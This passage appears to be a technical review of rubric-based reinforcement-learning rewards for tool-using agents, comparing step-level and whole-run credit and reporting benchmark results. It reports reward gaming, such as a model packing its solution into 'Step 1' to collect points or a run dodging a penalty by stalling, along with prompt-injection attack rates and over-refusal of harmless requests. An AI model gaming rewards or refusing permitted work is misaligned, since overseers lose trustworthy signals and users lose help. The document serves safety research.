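The agent that destroyed the contract earns a much higher reward. For such cases, RUBAS lets GPT-5.1 mark an item as strict. If a run fails a strict item, the whole dimension receives a penalty score, however many of its other items the run met. Suppose the item about the contract is strict and the penalty is −1. That agent's reward then drops to 4.5/8.5, or 0.53, which is still higher than 0.41. A strict item overrides only its own dimension's score, whereas the rule in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* sets the entire reward to zero.

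Two more terms deal with unfinished runs and missing reasoning. A run that hits the token limit before finishing gets −0.5 regardless of its content. A finished run that fails every item gets −1, so on a harmful task an agent scores higher by rambling until it runs out of tokens than by complying. A finished run whose last message contains no reasoning loses 0.6. The researchers added this penalty because a policy could learn to leave out its reasoning as a shortcut to passing the safety items. With the penalty, a perfect refusal without reasoning earns 0.4 instead of 1.0. The term tests only whether the reasoning is empty, so a single irrelevant sentence would avoid it.

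RUBAS then applies basic GRPO to groups of eight runs. The rubric covers individual calls and their arguments, but GRPO assigns credit to the run as a whole. The experiment can therefore show whether including tool calls in the reward helps, but not whether directing the reward at the call responsible for it helps, as CM2 and DRACO try to do.

### The training tasks

The training set has 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. To create a harmful or sensitive task, the researchers usually draw one of ten kinds of harm, such as financial loss or a privacy breach, and one of six groups of failure, such as choosing the wrong tool or giving an argument too broad a scope. GPT-5.1 turns the combination into a short user request and a simulated environment with suitable tools. The 82 environments have 805 tools in total. Each run lasts at most four turns.

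On 85% of the tasks, the agent should either make no tool call or stop as soon as the danger becomes clear. The argument items carry a twelfth of the total weight on these tasks, so most of what an agent could learn about passing safe values to a tool had to come from the other 353 tasks.

The short runs also leave little room for harm that builds up over many calls. The templates could catch some of it, since code checks all the calls in a run together. For instance, an item that allows only one deletion would stop an agent from removing both the contract and its backup, but GPT-5.1 would have to write that item before the run.

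Cheap checks made the experiment easy to scale. Training used about 56,000 runs, with eight runs of each task in each of three passes through the data. It took roughly 3.5 hours on eight GPUs for Qwen3-8B. Grading that many runs at DRACO's cost of 17 cents each would have added about $9,600.

Synthetic tasks make this scale possible, but the researchers acknowledge that such tasks may not reflect deployed agents, whose users give vaguer instructions and whose tools have side effects that no simulation includes. They recommend validation with live tools and real instructions.

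### Two simpler rewards

The first baseline, called Rule, gives a finished run a reward of either 1 or 0. On a benign task, the agent earns 1 by calling any tool. On a sensitive task, it must call at least one tool, and every tool it calls must be on a safe list. On a harmful task, it must refuse and call no tools.

Rule gives the policy less to learn from than RUBAS does when every attempt fails in the same way. If all eight attempts at a harmful task make a forbidden call, Rule gives each of them 0 and training changes nothing, even if one attempt refuses to go further after the call. Suppose that only the tool-use and response dimensions of RUBAS are active, and that this attempt fails every tool-use criterion but meets every response criterion. RUBAS gives it (−3.0 + 2.5)/5.5, or −0.09, while an attempt that complies with the harmful request throughout gets −1. Training can then reinforce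 the partial refusal, but it also reinforces the forbidden call.

Rule is a reduced version of a reward that Sha, Tian and colleagues developed at Ant Group and described in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Besides acting or refusing, the agent in the original can ask the user for confirmation, and it must do so when a legitimate request involves a sensitive tool. The training environment answers yes or no at random, and the agent earns the reward only if it asked and then followed the answer. In one of the published examples, a system administrator asks the trained agent to delete a folder of temporary files, and the agent requests approval first.

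Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward against malicious users and malicious tool responses. Its score on their own set of malicious requests rose from 0.9 to 99.9 out of 100, and the rate of successful attacks through tool responses on the public InjecAgent benchmark fell from 36.8% to 28.3%. However, its accuracy on the live part of a public function-calling test fell from 75.2% to 54.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 42.2%. Sha and colleagues nonetheless describe the loss in ordinary tool use as small.

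RUBAS omits the confirmation step from its version of Rule. An agent that stops to ask about a sensitive request before calling any tool gets no reward, so this baseline discourages a behaviour that the original was designed to teach.

The second baseline uses Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B to judge the whole run, with a reward of +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. The classifier sees only the user's instruction and the agent's final reply, so an agent could delete the contract, report that the folder is tidy, and still be rated safe.

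Qwen3Guard might not have been much use even if it had seen the tool calls. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) labelled individual tool calls as safe, controversial or unsafe, then tested a range of models on them, counting controversial calls as unsafe. Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the unsafe calls in runs with openly malicious requests. It caught only 7.6% and 1.7% in two sets of runs that included prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained for this task, caught 94% and 89% in those two sets. A reward from such a model would have been a harder baseline for RUBAS to beat.

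### Results on three models

The average risk combines four benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases covering ten ways agents fail. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in tool responses, AgentHarm contains openly malicious requests, and the Agent Security Bench setting used here puts an attacker's instructions directly into the prompt. Utility is accuracy on 2,501 function-calling problems from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each cell below gives average risk, then utility, in percent.

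| Model | Before training | Rule | Guard model | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 / 83.7 | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.0 / 79.2 | 15.9 / 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 / 85.3 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 24.8 / 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 / 68.4 | 24.6 / 0.0 | 20.7 / 0.0 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, nearly all of RUBAS's lead over Rule comes from two benchmarks. Lower scores are better, and RUBAS scored 16.3% on Agent-SafetyBench, compared with 29.4% for Rule, and 47.3% on Agent Security Bench, compared with 65.0%. Both methods scored close to zero on the other two benchmarks. Even in the best result on Agent Security Bench, almost half of the direct attacks succeeded.

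Of the 805 training tools, 565 have names from Agent-SafetyBench and 112 have names from InjecAgent. The researchers wrote new definitions and code for the tools and used none of the test prompts. The shared names may still make the tests somewhat familiar to the trained model, which could explain part of the fall from 52.7%. Familiarity is less likely to explain the lead over Rule and the guard model, because they appear to have been trained on the same tasks.

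The lead over Rule shrinks to 1.6 points on Qwen3-14B, and on Agent Security Bench the two are level at about 78%. The researchers ran extra training seeds only for models that had collapsed. Every other figure in the table comes from a single run, so a difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance.

GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. RUBAS cut its score on AgentHarm from 23.6% to 2.5% and on Agent-SafetyBench from 54.7% to 40.4%. Direct attacks succeeded about 70% of the time both before and after training. The researchers suggest that the small number of active parameters limited how much the model could learn, or that fine-tuning disrupted the routing of harmful requests to the parts of the network that handle them.

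Both baselines destroyed this model's ability to use tools. It repeated itself or failed to issue calls, and did so again with two more seeds. Its average risk was still lower than with RUBAS, because an agent that can't call tools can't do much damage with them. A third version, trained by direct preference optimization on pairs of runs ranked by the RUBAS reward, also collapsed, with an average risk of 6.9% and a utility of zero. The risk figures therefore mean little without the utility figures. The preference pairs came from Qwen3-8B regardless of which model was being trained, so this third collapse is weak evidence about the rubric itself.

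RUBAS lowered the two Qwen models' utility by 4.2 and 2.8 points and raised GLM-4.7-Flash's by 2.6. The agents also became more honest about their tools. On ToolBeHonest, which tests whether a model invents tool capabilities or results, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 33.6 to 61.6. RUBAS had the best score on all three models.

### Removing one dimension at a time

The researchers also trained four versions that each lacked one dimension. The results for the full rubric match those of Qwen3-8B.

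| Dimension removed | Average risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| response | 27.9 | almost unchanged |
| tool use | 21.6 | almost unchanged |
| arguments | 9.7 | 75.7 |
| helpfulness | slightly lower | 77.4 |

The response items, which include the refusal item, the only one graded by a model, mattered most for safety. Without them, average risk was higher than with the Rule baseline, even though the rubric still checked tools and arguments. The tool-use items contributed 5.7 points, about half as much as the response items, which is still a real contribution if it holds up over repeated runs.

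Dropping the argument items made the agent safer on the benchmarks but less useful. The researchers think this happens because the agent gets less guidance on which arguments are appropriate and completes tasks less reliably. A simpler possibility is that the agent acts less often. Most of these benchmarks count successful attacks, so an agent that attempts fewer calls will fall for fewer attacks, even if it is no better at choosing arguments such as a path or an amount. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

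The argument items would protect the contract in a folder that the agent is supposed to clean, but a benchmark made up mostly of attacks and malicious requests would hardly show the harm of leaving them out. A developer who looked only at the table might well give up 3.8 points of utility to get a risk of 9.7%.

A published example comes close to that situation. A user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps and free as much space as possible. The agents trained with Rule, with the guard model and by plain imitation of safe runs all deleted a camera app and a banking app without asking. The RUBAS agent asked the user which apps to remove. The researchers present this as recognition of the risk, but the agent did not mention risk in its reasoning. It concluded that none of its tools could report the size of an app, so it had to ask. The search tool did report sizes, as the other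 agents had found by calling it. The RUBAS agent acted safely, but it would lose its reason for asking if the tool's description mentioned memory use.

### Other safety training that grades single calls

Search agents offer a more direct test, because every search query is a tool call that a grader can judge separately. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains such an agent with a safety reward for the final output and another, weighted at only 0.01, for each query. In a published comparison, an agent trained without the query reward issued an unsafe query and then gave a harmful answer, whereas the agent trained with it searched safely and answered constructively. This single comparison illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how often it works.

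Grading a query doesn't require written criteria. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary training on harmless questions gradually makes a search agent's queries less safe. To counter this, its training method feeds each query's context to a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty that grows with how far the model's internal state at the start of the query points in a direction associated with harmful searches. This restored all three safety measures to the original model's level with little loss of accuracy. Developers can see which query was penalized, but they can't read the reason as they could with a rubric item.

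Other projects use reinforcement learning to train the grader rather than the agent. To train TS-Guard, Mou and colleagues labelled about 2,200 tool calls by whether the user's request was harmful, whether the call was connected to an attack, and how safe the call was. TS-Guard predicts all three labels, and its reward starts at 1 and drops by a third for each wrong prediction, so the reward works like a checklist with a known answer key. Training on all three labels gave better detection and fewer false alarms than training on the safety rating alone. During use, TS-Guard checks each call before it runs and gives the agent feedback. Mou and colleagues list training the guard and agent separately as a limitation and propose training them together in future work.

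In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their guard model had learned from examples to reject too many harmless calls. An agent rewarded by such a guard would presumably learn to do less. They generated safe and unsafe runs that share the same history and split at one risky call, which separates the safety of that call from its context. They also added harmless runs that use similar tools, so that the guard could not treat the choice of tool as a sign of danger. They then gave extra weight in GRPO to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was getting wrong more often. The gap in accuracy between the classes was 8.0 points, compared with 13.0 under ordinary GRPO. StepGuard's accuracy averaged 84.8% on two sets of single calls.

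Some safety researchers prefer to judge whole runs. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) argue that under a single score, an agent that follows a planted instruction and backs out late can rank as high as one that refuses at once. They have a language model compare four runs of a task in pairs and choose the safer run in each pair. A run's safety reward is the number of comparisons it wins. RUBAS can also separate the late abort from the early refusal, but only if the rubric forbids the tool that the agent used before backing out, whereas pairwise comparison doesn't require anyone to identify that tool in advance. The results of this training varied with the starting model. It halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm, from 0.18 to 0.09, but raised Phi-4's from 0.06 to 0.09 while cutting the share of harmless requests Phi-4 refused from 43% to 19%.

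*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids weighted sums for a different reason. In a weighted sum, a high safety score can make up for a useless refusal. The method has the agent repair its failed runs and discards any repair that falls below a usefulness threshold, refuses too broadly or is not a valid run. It then keeps the remaining repairs that no other candidate beats across all the objectives.

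In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a safety check for every step but did not use it in reinforcement learning. Their agent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and after each action, code checks for hazards such as the use of a planted password. One detected hazard marks the whole run as unsafe, even if the agent later undoes the damage. The researchers first trained the agent to imitate safe runs, then applied GRPO with a reward for task completion alone. During the GRPO stage, task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks that the agent avoided fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

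## Training experiments on rewarding each call or the whole run

RUBAS left open whether an agent learns better when the reward goes to the step that earned it. Two training experiments with tool-using agents seem to give opposite answers. In CM2, agents rewarded for each step learned fastest at first, but their training also collapsed earliest, while rewarding whole runs kept working. In ARCO, step rewards beat every alternative, and rubric scores for whole runs often did worse than a plain check of the final answer. All the experiments in this section measured task success.

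### CM2: a fast start and an early collapse

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,000 synthetic dialogues, most of which needed several turns and several tool calls. GPT-5 wrote the checklists from recorded solutions, at about $0.10 a dialogue. The roughly 5,000 tools were simulated. If the agent made exactly the same call as in the recording, it got the recorded response. Otherwise, a language model with 3 billion active parameters made up a response in the same format. The same model also graded the agent.

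To compare placements, the researchers changed how they converted verdicts into advantages. At first the step-level version performed best, followed by the turn-level and run-level versions. The order later reversed as the step-level version collapsed, then the turn-level version, while the run-level version kept improving. The researchers therefore recommend detailed criteria with coarse reward placement, or "sparse in assignment; dense in criteria".

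The evidence for this is one set of curves showing the checklist reward on held-out dialogues. The turn-level and step-level agents have no benchmark scores, so the results below compare the run-level agent only with imitation learning and the grader.

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a first set of 8,000 dialogues | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
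| Further imitation, on the CM2 dialogues | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| CM2 instead of further imitation | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The grader itself | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

Agents trained with the checklist reward scored higher than those trained by imitation on the same dialogues, by 8 points on τ²-Bench (which simulates customer service), about 10 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, and 13 on ToolSandbox. The checklist-trained agent also outscored the model that graded it on every benchmark except τ²-Bench. Zhang and colleagues attribute that exception to length, because training limited dialogues to 10,000 tokens and 30 turns, while τ²-Bench can require over 30,000 tokens and up to 200 turns.

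### ARCO: step scores ahead in six comparisons

Tian and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to answer questions that need facts from several passages. They took 2,000 training questions and 500 evaluation questions from each of three datasets. The models could search up to three times before answering on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and up to six times on MuSiQue. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the known answer, first for Qwen and then for Llama.

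| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 35.4 / 28.0 | 60.8 / 51.0 | 23.2 / 12.6 |
| Outcome only, better of two methods | 41.0 / 35.0 | 63.4 / 58.2 | 26.0 / 18.8 |
| Run-level rubric, best of three methods | 38.0 / 30.2 | 61.4 / 53.8 | 26.6 / 16.0 |
| Step-level score without a rubric | 38.6 / 29.4 | 62.0 / 49.6 | 25.8 / 16.6 |
| ARCO | 42.8 / 36.4 | 65.2 / 59.6 | 27.4 / 21.6 |

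ARCO scored highest in all six combinations of dataset and model, beating the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.8 points. In five of the six, all three methods that used rubrics to score whole runs, including the one from *Rubrics as Rewards*, scored below both outcome-only methods. On HotpotQA, Qwen scored lower after training with two of these rubric methods than after imitation alone.

A lead of 0.8 points on 500 questions is a difference of four questions. The methods rank in the same order in all six combinations, which is better evidence than any single lead. Tian and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, which they chose by its score on these same questions.

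ARCO trains its rubric model alongside the agent, whereas the three run-level rubric methods use a frozen commercial model as grader. The comparison would need a run-level version of ARCO's own rubric model to isolate the effect of where the reward is applied, but it doesn't include one.

Two other results suggest that scoring steps was not enough on its own. The method that scores steps without a rubric, and also keeps its scoring model frozen, never beat the better outcome-only method. When Tian and colleagues removed the written criteria from ARCO but kept its step scores, exact matches on HotpotQA fell to 39.8% for Qwen and 35.2% for Llama, close to the better outcome-only method's 41.0% and 35.0%.

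ARCO's scores for tool calls also predicted success only weakly. When a search from a successful run was compared with one from a failed run, the search from the successful run scored higher only 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For final answers, the figure was 82% to 87%. A perfect figure for searches would be suspicious, because a run can include a sensible search and still fail, but the gap between searches and final answers is large. Each search is also credited with the scores of all later steps, so much of its reward may have come from the final answer.

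The disagreement with CM2 is therefore less direct than it looks. CM2's run-level reward adds up separate checks of individual items throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues kept those checks and changed only where credit was assigned, while Tian and colleagues also changed the grader and the criteria.

### The same rubrics and grader at both levels

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of where to place the reward, using written reasoning. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, they trained models on mathematics, rewarding the whole solution in one version and individual steps in the other, called SRaR. Both versions used the same rubrics and the same frozen grader.

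To measure how often a single reward for a whole solution would mislead Qwen3-8B, another language model first checked every step in 1,000 of its solutions. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and the reward would reinforce them. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and the same reward would discourage them.

For about 16,500 problems, GPT-5 compared correct and flawed solutions and wrote a rubric with 7.5 items on average. An item describes an expected step, a known mistake or an unusually good idea. The grader decides whether each item applies and names the step it concerns. SRaR adds up the points for each step and compares the total with the totals for the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem:

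advantage of a step = outcome advantage of the solution + (step's points − mean for that step) / standard deviation for that step

Suppose a correct solution has an outcome advantage of +1, and its third step scores two standard deviations below the average third step. That step gets an advantage of 1 − 2 = −1, so training discourages it, whereas DRACO's rule can't discourage a step in a correct solution.

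SRaR raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 72.5% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 69.0% for the whole-solution rubric and 67.3% for a strong outcome-only method. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 75.8%, 73.1% and 72.3% respectively. SRaR still beat the whole-solution rubric when Xie and colleagues kept only one type of item, with gains of 2.9 to 4.3 points on Qwen3-8B. On four programming benchmarks, its lead was only 0.2 to 1.5 points.

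The reasoning improved too. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, 85.2% of steps were correct, compared with 80.8% under the whole-solution rubric. In a larger sample from the same competition, the model kept repeating or revising its own work in 26.5% of solutions, compared with 48.1% under the whole-solution rubric. The untrained model's rate was 56.8%, so the whole-solution rubric did not introduce this problem, but it did raise the average number of self-correcting phrases from 0.9 to 25.4.

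One variant, however, merged the outcome and the rubric into a single number and assigned it to the steps the grader had cited. It reached 72.1%, almost the same as the full method. If every cited step received the same number, as the description suggests, most of the gain came from leaving the uncited steps alone and little from ranking one cited step above another.

SRaR's "steps" are also numbered paragraphs of text, with no tool responses between them. Xie and colleagues list tool use among the settings they have not verified.

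### What could reconcile the results

#### Noise at every step

Zhang and colleagues blame noise in the grader, which makes some errors even on yes/no items. When individual steps are rewarded, each error acts directly on a particular step.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with one item of weight 0.1, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of good steps. If the other runs in the group are flawless, their average reward and the baseline for each item are both 0.9. The table leaves out CM2's backfilling and sets the standard deviation to 1.

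| Run | Run-level advantage | Step-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, but the grader wrongly fails step 4 | 0 at every step | −0.9 at step 4, +0.1 at the rest |
| A real mistake at step 7, and the grader also wrongly fails step 4 | −0.1 at every step | −0.9 at steps 4 and 7, +0.1 at the rest |

The grader's error has no effect in the first run with run-level placement, but it strongly discourages a good step with step-level placement. The noise has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for a single verdict and 0.3/√10, or about 0.09, for the average of ten.

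But averaging also weakens the useful information. In the second run, the real mistake gets −0.1 instead of −0.9, the same reward as the eight steps that the agent and the grader both got right. With step-level placement, the grader's random errors also cancel out over many runs. A good step gets +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, which adds up to zero, whereas a real mistake gets −0.9 nearly every time. Step-level placement is therefore right on average but has larger individual errors, which would fit a fast start followed by instability.

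CM2's step-level rule could also enlarge those errors, because backfilling can spread one wrong verdict over several steps and a minor item counts in full when it is the only one still eligible. Zhang and colleagues instead point to GRPO's normalization, but they set the standard deviation to 1, so dividing by it could not have magnified the noise.

Grading errors can still add noise when the reward is assigned to the whole run. All versions of CM2 give the reward for an item as soon as the grader marks it as met. If the grader wrongly passes an unmet item 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in twenty checks is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

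Zhang and colleagues suggest that majority votes or a stronger grader might make step-level rewards viable, but they did not train agents that way. Training with a smaller learning rate would also show whether the collapse came from noisy updates or large ones. SRaR offers indirect evidence that some noise is tolerable. Its grader agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of verdicts and, when both named a step, on 80.7% of the steps. With a much smaller model as the grader, SRaR still scored 71.0%, two points above the whole-solution rubric.

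#### Baselines matched to the step

ARCO compares each step only with steps at the same position, but Tian and colleagues did not test it without this matching. Only SRaR directly tests a similar idea. Its average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.8% when Xie and colleagues removed the comparison between same-numbered steps.

That collapse happened because items that every solution met still earned points, not because of random noise. The model packed its entire solution into "Step 1", where it could collect all of those points. An agent that can put several tool calls in one step could do something similar. DRACO discards items that every run passed, so they earn no reward. *TRCA* (2026) addresses a related problem in long runs, where an agent can earn the same step reward repeatedly. It adds a second reward, given only when a step meets an item for the first time.

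CM2's step-level rule subtracts a baseline for each item, so it would not similarly reward successes common to every run. But it does credit pointless steps that happen to precede a success. Zhang and colleagues do not describe what the collapsed agents were doing. Such a description would help distinguish noise from exploitation of the rule.

#### Length of the run and of training

Long runs give a grader more chances to make mistakes, and an early call may affect the result only through many later ones. ARCO's runs had at most seven actions, while CM2's could last 30 turns with several calls in each. None of these papers varied the length of the run while comparing rewards for each call with rewards for the whole run. However, in the closest evidence, SRaR's advantage over the whole-solution rubric was larger on benchmarks with longer solutions, with a correlation of 0.91 across six benchmarks.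 Those solutions averaged only 1.6 to 3.6 steps, depending on the benchmark, which is too few to show what happens at 30.

Long runs also make whole-run grading harder. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that language models did much worse at choosing the better of two runs once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) found general ratings of long runs too inconsistent for stable training. It replaced them with a rubric for each task but still graded the complete run, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues recommend.

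The length of training may matter as much. CM2's final training took 680 hours on 64 GPUs. ARCO reached its best checkpoints between 1.3 and 15.5 hours after the step scores replaced the outcome reward. Those checkpoints could come from an early phase like the one when CM2's step-level version was also ahead. If ARCO collapsed later, a table of best checkpoints would not show it. Longer training curves for ARCO would be an easy way to test this explanation.

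#### Frozen and co-trained graders

A frozen grader may become less useful as the agent improves. Once the agent has learned to search, "did it search?" no longer separates good runs from bad ones. Tian and colleagues argue that their rubric model stays useful because they train it on the agent's latest runs, but they did not measure the benefit against a frozen copy. SRaR's step-level version still did better with a frozen grader, which shows that step rewards can help without co-training, at least in mathematics. Co-training could still matter over a long training run in which the agent's tool calls change.

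### Graded rewards for a single search query

In this literature, "dense" can describe a reward that arrives at many steps or one that takes many values instead of just 0 and 1. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning. Its agent rewrites a user's question as a search query and receives one reward for it, so the experiment can't show where in a run to place rewards. It does test the other half of CM2's recommendation, which is to use detailed criteria.

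With a yes/no reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, and many groups are like this. If each attempt at a question has a 10% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A graded reward can still rank the failed attempts, so GRPO can learn from them.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard collected expert judgments on about 100 rewritten questions and turned the experts' explanations into four criteria. A frozen grader scores each criterion from 0 to 2. One criterion, for example, is whether the query preserves the names and dates that the answer depends on. The reward combines the weighted rubric score with an automatic measure of how well the search worked. Although a financial setting motivated the work, the training and test questions came from Natural Questions, a public dataset of general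 questions.

| Treatment of the question | Groups with differing rewards | Answer found in the top three passages |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Training on a yes/no search reward | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Training on a graded search reward | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Training on the graded reward and rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasize the gain of about 6 points over the yes/no reward. However, the agent trained with the yes/no reward did worse than searching for the user's original question, and the best rubric agent beat the original question by only 2.1 points. The training settings also differed, because the researchers resampled groups with identical rewards only when they used graded rewards.

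Comparing the two graded rewards is fairer. Adding the rubric raised the result by 1.7 to 2.1 points while hardly changing how many groups provided a training signal. This suggests the criteria helped by rewarding better queries, not just by producing more varied scores. The result is consistent with CM2's case for detailed criteria, although the experiment involved a single action and one training run per setting.

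### Harmful calls under either placement

None of these experiments measured harm, and most of their agents had little opportunity to cause any. ARCO's agent could only search supplied passages, SRaR used no tools, and Bansal and colleagues graded a single query. CM2 had a wider range of tools, but they were simulated, so actions such as deletions had no real effect.

CM2's checklists could also miss a harmful extra call. Zhang and colleagues instruct GPT-5, which writes them, not to limit the number of tool calls and to accept different procedures that meet the user's requirements. An agent asked to find a file in the Downloads folder could report its location and then delete another file, such as a contract. Unless a checklist item covered other files, the agent would receive full marks wherever the reward was placed.

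If the checklist does cover the deletion, step-level reward would put most of the penalty on the delete call, whereas run-level reward could still reinforce that call if the rest of the run was better than average. This is a good reason to expect faster learning from step-level reward, but harmful calls may be rare, which would make the grader's false alarms matter more. If one deletion in 100 is harmful, and the grader flags it along with 5% of the 99 harmless ones, about five of every six penalties fall on harmless deletions. The agent might then learn to delete less often instead of choosing more carefully what to delete.

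It is unknown whether step-level training would remain stable long enough to teach that distinction. A direct test would train the same agent with the same checklist and grader, once rewarding each call and once rewarding the whole run, on tasks where a harmful call makes success easier. It would count the harmful calls that remain and the harmless ones that the agent stops making. Training would continue well past the point where CM2's step-level version collapsed.

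## Training experiments on fixed and generated rubrics

Most experiments on where to place rewards took the criteria as given, but a developer also has to decide who writes them and when. Gandhi and colleagues trained the same agent with a fixed rubric and with generated ones, each with and without DRACO's step credit. On tasks similar to the training tasks, generated rubrics with step credit did clearly best, while either change alone added about a point over the fixed rubric without step credit. On harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, that fixed rubric did about as well as generated rubrics with step credit.

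These results measure task success. The one safety comparison in this section comes from *RUBAS*, and it varied the weights rather than the items.

### From one rubric for everything to one per step

The invented items below show how the choice might look for the agent that clears the Downloads folder.

| Choice | Example of an item | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| One rubric for all tasks | The agent changes only what the user meant it to change | DRACO's fixed-rubric baseline |
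| One rubric per task | The installers are gone and the contract remains | CM2, RUBAS |
| A rubric revised after reading the agent's runs | The agent opens files with unclear names before deleting anything | DRACO |
| A rubric for each step | This delete call names a file that the agent has already identified as an installer | ARCO |

A fixed rubric makes results comparable across training. If the agent passes an item on 80% of runs early in training and 90% later, it has improved on that item, at least by the grader's scores. Generated items don't allow this comparison because they change along with the agent. In a small check of 14 pairs, GPT-5.4's final lists for the same task at different points in DRACO's training had only a little more than half their items in common.

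Fixed rubrics are also easier to audit. A person can read DRACO's 21 fixed items before training starts, but the full method produced 6,245 distinct items in 99 training steps. Scoring six runs against a fixed rubric also takes six grader calls instead of about 20.

The argument for generated items is that they fit the task. Of DRACO's distinct items, 84.4% applied to just one of the 90 training tasks. For example, when a user asked the agent to accept payment requests from coworkers and friends, the items covered whether it had used the contact list to decide who qualified, and whether it had approved all the eligible requests and no others. A fixed rubric can only require the agent to "apply the task's conditions correctly", so the grader has to work out what those conditions are. Some fixed items will also be irrelevant to many tasks. The item on handling dates and times did not apply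 to 67.6% of the runs the grader checked against it.

Tian and colleagues extend the argument to individual steps. They generate new criteria for each action because different actions can fail in different ways. A search can look for the wrong person or repeat an earlier query, while a final answer can lack support. Generating the criteria requires an extra model call per step.

### DRACO's comparison on AppWorld

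AppWorld is a simulated environment in which an agent writes code to operate nine apps, such as a music player and a payment service. Unit tests check whether the agent completed the task. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks for 100 steps. To build the fixed rubric, they collected eight runs of each task from the untrained agent, had GPT-5.4 propose criteria, and reduced these to 21 items.

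The agents were evaluated on 168 ordinary tasks and 417 challenge tasks, which include apps the agents hadn't seen in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on a single attempt and the percentage completed on all three attempts, averaged over the last three saved versions of each trained agent.

| Reward | Grader calls per six runs | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, all three | Challenge, one attempt | Challenge, all three |
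|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 69.4 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 31.7 |
| Outcome (unit tests) | 0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 40.4 |
| Fixed rubric | 6 | 81.1 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 45.6 |
| Fixed rubric and step credit | 12 | 81.9 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 41.9 |
| Generated rubrics | 14 | 82.1 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 42.5 |
| Generated rubrics and step credit | 20 | 85.3 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 43.9 |

On the ordinary tasks, step credit alone added 0.8 points to the fixed rubric's score and generated items alone added 1.0, each less than two tasks out of 168. Both together added 4.2 points, or about seven tasks. They improved reliability more, raising the share of tasks completed in all three attempts by 8.1 points. The gain was also larger on scenarios, which are sets of related tasks that the agent must complete in full, where the score rose from 59.9% to 70.6%.

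Gandhi and colleagues trained each version only once. For the first three rubric versions, scores on the ordinary tasks had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.3 points across the last three checkpoints, so the differences between 81.1%, 81.9% and 82.1% mean little. The full method's lead is larger than this variation, but a second training run could still change it.

Part of the improvement over the untrained agent may be unrelated to the criteria. An agent trained on random rewards scored 74.0%, 4.6 points above the untrained agent. This gain could also be chance, because the untrained agent's score varied by more than 4.6 points between evaluations.

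Agents trained with any of the four rubric versions scored higher on the ordinary tasks than those trained with the outcome reward, even though the rubric-trained agents never had access to the unit tests. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the agent's own, wrote and graded the rubrics, so the higher scores don't show that rubrics are inherently better than checking the result. When the agent's own model wrote and graded them, DRACO scored 81.1%, the same as the fixed rubric graded by GPT-5.4.

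The challenge tasks provide much weaker support for generated items. The agent trained with the plain fixed rubric was the most consistent, completing 45.6% of tasks on all three attempts, compared with 43.9% for full DRACO. It also completed slightly more scenarios on a single attempt (42.4% compared with 40.7%), though full DRACO was ahead by one point on single tasks. One possible explanation, which Gandhi and colleagues did not test, is that general habits, such as reading an app's documentation or fetching every page of a list, carry over to new apps, whereas the right way to select payment requests does not. On this evidence, a developer whose agent will use many unfamiliar tools has little reason to choose generated rubrics.

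### Why the fixed rubric stopped helping

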